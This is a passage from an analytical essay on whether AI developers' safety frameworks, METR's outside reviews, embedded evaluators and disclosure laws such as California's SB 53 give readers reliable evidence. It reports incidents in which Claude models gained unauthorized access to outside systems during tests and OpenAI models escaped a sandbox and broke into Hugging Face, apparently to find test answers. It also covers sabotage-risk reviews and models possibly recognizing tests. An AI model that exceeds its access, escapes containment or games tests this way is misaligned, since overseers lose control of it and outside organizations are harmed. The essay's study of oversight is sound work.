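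The obvious objection is that Anthropic removed the promise just as keeping it was becoming burdensome. Under the older policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, the company said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the duty to publish such a case. In Anthropic's defense, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it didn't consider the threshold crossed.

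### Is it better to drop a promise one wouldn't keep?

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0, worrying that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks because doing so no longer meant breaking a well-known promise. They thought a pause would also have given governments a credible warning, whereas a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but justified a release would attract less attention. They worried that other companies might cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals.

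They became more positive after a closer look, because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard and no other leading developer explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused, and preferred that it be honest about that rather than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Their overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond.

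Readers benefit when developers are honest enough to withdraw promises they wouldn't keep. Suppose ten developers promise to pause, but only three would. A reader should put the chance that any one of them would pause at 30%. If five of the other seven withdraw their promises, the chance for each remaining developer rises to 60%, because three of those five would pause. Readers also learn not to count on the five that withdrew.

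A public promise can change a developer's intentions, which this argument treats as fixed. Managers who want to carry on might pause to avoid the embarrassment of breaking the promise, and safety staff can point to it when they argue for a delay. Anthropic said its old policy had helped in this way by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model. Dropping a promise can therefore make a framework more informative but less binding.

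Readers who have watched a company withdraw its best-known commitment should also give less weight to its other promises, at least those that could become expensive to keep. Williams and Freund agree that trust will depend on whether Anthropic follows through.

### The first crossing under the new rules

The threshold for AI research soon tested the new policy. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, which it defines as doubling the pace. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 9 times. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, a gain of 81 times.

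In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that to meet the threshold, the pace of progress must also be double the fastest it had sustained without much help from AI. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 times to 3 times without AI, and AI kept it at 9. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture runaway improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown isn't evidence of that. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic made the change only a week before the date covered by its next Risk Report. In that report, it estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the company might already have crossed the threshold.

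On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended filing for the company's stock market listing, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said its current models had not shown as much.

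This fits Anthropic's argument that a lower penalty makes it easier to admit crossing a threshold. But the models had also improved a great deal since February, so we can't tell whether the company would have made the same admission under the old policy.

By then, Anthropic's policy for this threshold mostly described work that was already under way. The company had started its ambitious security research by April, and it had declared its internal red-teaming goal complete a month before the filing. Detailed logging of its development work had been a Roadmap goal since February. The main additional duty is to have an outsider review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model beyond the threshold. The 2025 version would have called for stronger safeguards at a similar threshold, and a pause if Anthropic couldn't provide them, but Anthropic had never fully defined those safeguards.

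### A delay that the policy didn't require

Anthropic did slow down soon afterward. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the training would move from November to January, or later if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

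A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's stock market filing that it would not slow down on its own. The six-week delay counts against that conclusion. It is a sacrifice when competitors are only a few months behind, which makes it better evidence of care than a sentence in a framework. But outsiders can't easily confirm its length, because they don't know when training would otherwise have begun. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

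The delay is weaker evidence of whether the RSP binds Anthropic, because Amodei presented it as voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is an if-then promise too, but it has no threshold or test, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the condition had been met.

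### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first RSP. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to require safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in biology, hacking or AI research, and safeguards during development for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework.

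The revision lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions for outsiders, who would otherwise struggle to notice the change.

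In July 2025, OpenAI also activated safeguards under its framework. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution two months earlier, when its own tests were ambiguous.

Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. In February it added recommended levels of security against theft, and in September it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. The company has said that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, since securing one company's model achieves much less if an equally dangerous model is easy to steal elsewhere.

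All three companies therefore have a reason to relax, or not to strengthen, some safeguards if a competitor does less. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they could lower standards, because each company can cite another's relaxation to justify its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns of this.

### What the scores measure

That study scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

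Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

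The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. But a framework combining the 12 companies' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by adopting one another's practices.

This also suggests that the companies copied less than their similar outlines imply. Many modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note, but the best combination scored 20 percentage points higher than Anthropic's framework, which shows that other companies had made commitments that Anthropic had not.

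Other scores come closer to measuring conduct. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight voluntary commitments made to the White House from 2023 onward. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies disclosed publicly, so a company with excellent security that it never discussed could also have scored zero.

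The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their policies, test results and behavior. In December 2025 its highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. As with the other scores, nobody has shown that companies with better grades have fewer serious incidents.

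Even a good score for a framework may not last. Anthropic's framework topped the ranking in December 2025, when it still contained the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had removed that commitment by the end of February 2026.

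## Does outside review make a developer's safety report more informative?

Most of the evidence behind a risk report is private, so AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine it and publish a verdict. This could fix the main weakness of the checklists and badges, which was that nobody compared them with the work. But outside review can also become a formality, as it did for a British military aircraft.

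### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, and a second company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

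Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the British government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team didn't check the work properly, and QinetiQ endorsed it without properly reading the reports. All three assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

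QinetiQ worked for the ministry, so, unlike most ISO auditors, it did not depend on the firm whose work it was checking. But it did so little checking that its independence made little difference.

The three approvals were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose three careful checkers, working separately, would each overlook a serious flaw 30% of the time. All three would overlook it only about 3% of the time. But if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, that figure could be as high as 30%, in which case the second and third approvals would add nothing.

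### A year of METR reviews

The longest series of outside reviews in AI is METR's work on Anthropic's reports. The table summarizes five reviews.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Level of risk | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed it was very low | Good enough overall |
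| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | Agreed it was very low but not negligible | Weak on several points |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | An internal review, monitoring results, survey questions | Agreed it was very low | Did not adequately support the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misaligned models, as of July | Internal version of the Risk Report only | Agreed it was low, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
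| November 2026 | Automated research, as of July | Private report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Agreed it was low | An early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

Anthropic began its series of sabotage risk reports as practice for duties it might later take on. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to take, on their own initiative, harmful actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company filled in a checklist of assumptions on which METR expected its verdict to depend. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. At Anthropic's request, METR also commented publicly on the company's redactions, which it found small, clearly marked and justified on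 balance.

Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers what kind of evidence it had withheld about how its models differed in ability.

These improvements make the final report better evidence about the models but worse evidence about how carefully Anthropic works without help. A careless developer with a patient reviewer could publish much the same report as a careful one. METR handled this problem well in its next two rounds of review, in March and May. Each time, it published one review of the original report and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first.

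In March, METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's tests would detect misaligned behavior. The model might have recognized some of them as tests, and METR knew of mild misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. After reviewing the changes Anthropic was planning, METR still judged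 in the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR based its October 2026 review solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic didn't use its right to veto or redact the review, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

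In November METR again found that the private report gave a different impression from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", the increase that would cross the company's threshold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

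Both versions could be accurate, but a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. We can't tell whether the review sped up that decision.

### Is a reviewer that always agrees a rubber stamp?

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all five reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, but how strongly METR's agreement supports a claim of low risk depends on how often METR would also agree if the risk were not low. We can't determine that rate from these reviews. Suppose METR would endorse 95% of true claims of low risk. Its agreement would be 9.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one if it endorsed 10% of false claims, but only 1.9 times as likely if it endorsed half of them. An honest reviewer could still endorse that many false claims,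 because the developer's tests may miss the problem before the reviewer sees anything.

METR's criticisms of the evidence are easier to interpret. QinetiQ endorsed a safety case in which more than 40% of the hazards were still open, whereas METR noticed a single miscounted survey answer. METR also published unfavorable verdicts about a company whose cooperation it needed. A reviewer that treated the review as a formality would have had little reason to do either.

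In 2025 METR thought that Anthropic's evidence was rigorous enough to support its conclusion, but a year later it did not. This change is consistent with the decline in signal that critics of compliance documents expect, but it could have other causes. The reviews covered different risks, and METR's access varied. The models had also become much more capable, so Anthropic needed stronger evidence to reach the same conclusion. A report prepared as carefully as the one for Opus 4 could therefore still be inadequate for Mythos 5.

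The later reviews suggest that the reports contributed less to METR's conclusions. In May, METR based its agreement on tests and public experience from outside the report. In October, it relied mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will no longer hold as models improve.

METR relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which resembles the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. METR was much more careful, though. It stated how far its confidence depended on this record and treated the record as one piece of evidence among several. Still, the record was less complete than anyone knew at the time.

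### The transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have been online.

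In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed that this search had missed a set of them, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

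Anthropic, not METR, discovered the missing transcripts, because it had to put together a set for outside review. At the factories Boiral visited, preparing for an audit mostly meant rehearsing, but Anthropic's preparation exposed a gap in its records. Outside review can therefore be useful even before the reviewer reads anything, provided the developer must hand over raw records rather than a description of them.

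The fourth incident also shows why a lack of known incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone has searched well for them. METR's March review was still right that the public version of Opus 4.6 had been in use for weeks without a major incident, because the fourth incident took place during testing. But that serious incident had already happened, and METR could not take it into account because Anthropic had not found it yet.

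The larger search found all four incidents. With only a 50% chance of catching each one, it would have found them all about 6% of the time. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates the search's reliability a little. All four incidents came from tests built by the same partner and involved the same kind of error, so a search that could find one could probably find the others. A different kind of incident might be harder to spot, particularly for Claude, which was reviewing the behavior of other Claude models.

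### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond sending documents to reviewers and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate for the company, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

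OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope.

The table compares the companies' rights under these arrangements and two earlier ones. In the first, a pilot in early 2026, METR studied how AI agents might operate without authorization inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

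| Arrangement | Could the company block publication? | What could it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | No, but it could drop out silently | Sensitive information |
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | Yes | Anything |
| METR team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Certain sensitive findings |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information |

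A veto over publication distorts what readers learn even if the company seldom uses it. Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are critical and companies secretly block 30 of those. Only 20 of the 70 published reviews (29%) would then be critical, giving readers far too favorable an impression of the companies. The right to drop out silently has the same effect. Such terms may be acceptable in a pilot that depends on volunteers, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the exercise wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

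Giving up the veto is thus a real improvement. Boero (2026) states in the headline of a French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that the company can't silence the evaluators. But the company can still remove much of the material they would use to persuade people.

### Conclusions without the evidence

The November review came out of a much larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

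Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

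Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. The main public support is an index combining many test results, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From the public evidence alone, a careful reader could conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR based its estimate partly on material that readers can't see, and it conceded that they had to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

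Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what accelerates AI research would help any competitor, and spreading it could increase the risk METR was studying. But a developer that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

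METR's right to announce redactions helps because readers at least know that something is missing and which conclusions depend on it. In October 2025, METR could also say that the redactions were small and reasonable, but a year later it could say only that they were large.

### How independent is METR?

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, for several reasons. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal forum Just Security, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) also questions whether the arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

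Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, so the disclosure only partly answers the objection. METR's verdicts in May and October are a better answer, because a reviewer protecting its friends is unlikely to have published them. But in those verdicts METR asked Anthropic for better evidence, not to delay or withdraw a model, and it has not yet publicly concluded that a company must stop something expensive.

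Close ties could also do harm without any favoritism. People who share an office and a social circle tend to share assumptions, and a shared assumption made QinetiQ's approval worthless.

The financial objections are weaker. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, the units of text the company charges for, which Gyges points out are worth a great deal of money. For the November assessment, METR used them mostly to analyze data, so they were more like borrowed equipment than a fee. They are a greater concern if METR needs them for its other research, because a developer could stop supplying them. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, and a regular supply of free tokens does not clearly meet that standard.

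Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a program at RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. An investor three steps away from METR has little influence over what it publishes.

Staffing is a more practical problem, since METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took roughly 27 weeks of one person's work. Although that is a lot of time for a single question, it is very little for reviewing a whole company. No team of METR's size could read 481 million transcripts, so on matters like the January incident METR has to rely on searches that Anthropic designs and runs. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both companies.

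Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic has announced the arrangement publicly, so removing METR would attract attention and probably suspicion. It could more quietly refuse particular requests, or let the arrangement lapse and choose a friendlier evaluator.

Outsiders could spot an evaluator that is too friendly to the developer by comparing its conclusions with its evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this argument for publishing as much evidence as possible. Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence outsiders would need to make this comparison for the November assessment.

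## Does a legal duty to disclose keep the documents honest?

Developers can't opt out of a disclosure law the way they can end an arrangement with METR. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on each new model they release. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

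If the law makes all 100 developers in the earlier example publish a safety report, publishing has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it no longer helps readers tell careful developers from careless ones. Readers also get reports from developers that would otherwise have stayed silent. They then have to judge developers by what the reports contain, and the contents help only if lying has consequences for the developer. A missing report becomes a stronger warning, as long as readers know that the developer had to publish one.

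### Clinical trials

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry where researchers declare in advance the main outcome they will use to judge a treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

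| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Treatment helped on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Treatment did harm | 1 | 1 |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers could still have chosen the main outcome afterward, about half of the 25 could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. A positive result from a registered trial should therefore be stronger evidence than one from an unregistered trial.

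Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Routine heart care was improving, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their data had begun before the registry opened in 2000, so researchers must have registered them partway through.

Researchers must also post the results of many clinical trials within a year of finishing them. Congress created this duty in 2007, but regulators could not fine anyone for ignoring it until they issued a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that researchers had posted results for 2,686 of 4,209 trials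 (64%), and had done so on time for 1,722 (41%). Regulators could have imposed fines of more than $10,000 a day for missing results but had not fined anyone.

The duty probably still helped. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020, about 90% of the trials due to report results from 30 British universities had none on the American registry. US law applied to only four of these trials. The comparison is rough, because British researchers had less reason to use an American registry and may have published elsewhere.

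### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, an employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias and must post a summary of the audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software.

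We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, without having to explain the decision to anyone. The other 373 employers may have had no such software, may have honestly thought the law didn't apply, or may have ignored it. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 100%. When a law requires disclosure, outsiders can learn something from a missing document only if they can tell who was required to publish one.

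The posted audits are also hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also exclude some past data if they disclose the choice.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. Among 32 companies, the city had found one possible violation and the comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that posted nothing would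 therefore probably have avoided enforcement, while one that posted an embarrassing audit would have attracted attention.

### What the AI laws require

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's SB 53 requires developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize their assessments of those risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this summary.

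The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators could therefore check later whether the developer had redacted honestly.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The table compares what each set of rules covers.

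| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the framework? | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| What goes mainly to officials? | Reports of serious incidents, and of risks from models used internally | Reports of serious incidents | Full reports on each model, and on serious incidents |
| Is a false statement punishable? | Yes, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith | Yes | Yes, if officials asked for the information |
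| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An early draft of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. The record of ISO certificates suggests the Illinois audits will be worth more if developers can't choose and pay a lenient auditor.

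California's legislators weakened SB 53 in other ways before they passed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the late changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and adding the exception for good faith. Legislators also made developers' assessments of internally used models confidential.

### How much is a $1 million fine?

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that must publish a framework in California. A company with annual revenue of $13 billion, roughly what OpenAI reportedly took in during 2025, brings in that much in about 40 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $390 million.

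Suppose that company could release a product a week earlier by lying about a test, and that the product brings in 1% of its revenue. The extra week would be worth $2.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would lie even if it were certain to pay the California fine. The fine alone is therefore too small to make a large developer honest, but a company that lied would also risk its reputation, and several false statements could count as several violations. SB 53 also makes lies harder to hide by protecting employees with safety duties who report violations to the state's attorney general.

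### The first year of SB 53

Anthropic published a framework to comply with California's SB 53, separate from its responsible scaling policy. It said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the responsible scaling policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable. The law's ban on misleading statements is broader and covers anything a developer states about how it manages catastrophic risk. Breaking a voluntary promise could therefore carry less legal risk for Anthropic than lying about having kept it.

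In February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused it of violating California's new AI safety law. This was the first such public accusation. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as High under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

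OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also had no definitive test for the ability to work alone, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts. Even a legally binding promise does little to restrain a developer that can decide what the promise means on the day it releases the model.

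A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack in which its models escaped their sandbox, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nearly all the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe, but developers don't have to report this if it happens during a test designed to provoke deception.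 Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now considers it a mistake that the hack wasn't covered.

The hack led to a second accusation about OpenAI's framework. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that one of the models seemed to have reached the Critical level for hacking, at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place before continuing development. In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for the law to go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

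The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. The laws named on the complaint's first page are older ones on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. No fine under SB 53 seems to have been announced by early December 2026.

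The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, investigators learned of many incidents that the public had never heard about. They still complain that they got too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

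### Does liability make companies honest or vague?

Supporters of liability can appeal to Spence's reasoning. Under a ban on false statements, a careless developer that invents a test risks a penalty that a careful developer is unlikely to face for truthfully describing one. Specific claims should therefore become better evidence that a developer is careful.

Critics reply that lawyers will remove specific claims, because vague ones are safer and SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of detail. The case against OpenAI gives lawyers another reason to limit what companies promise, since the state is using OpenAI's assurances about strict testing against it.

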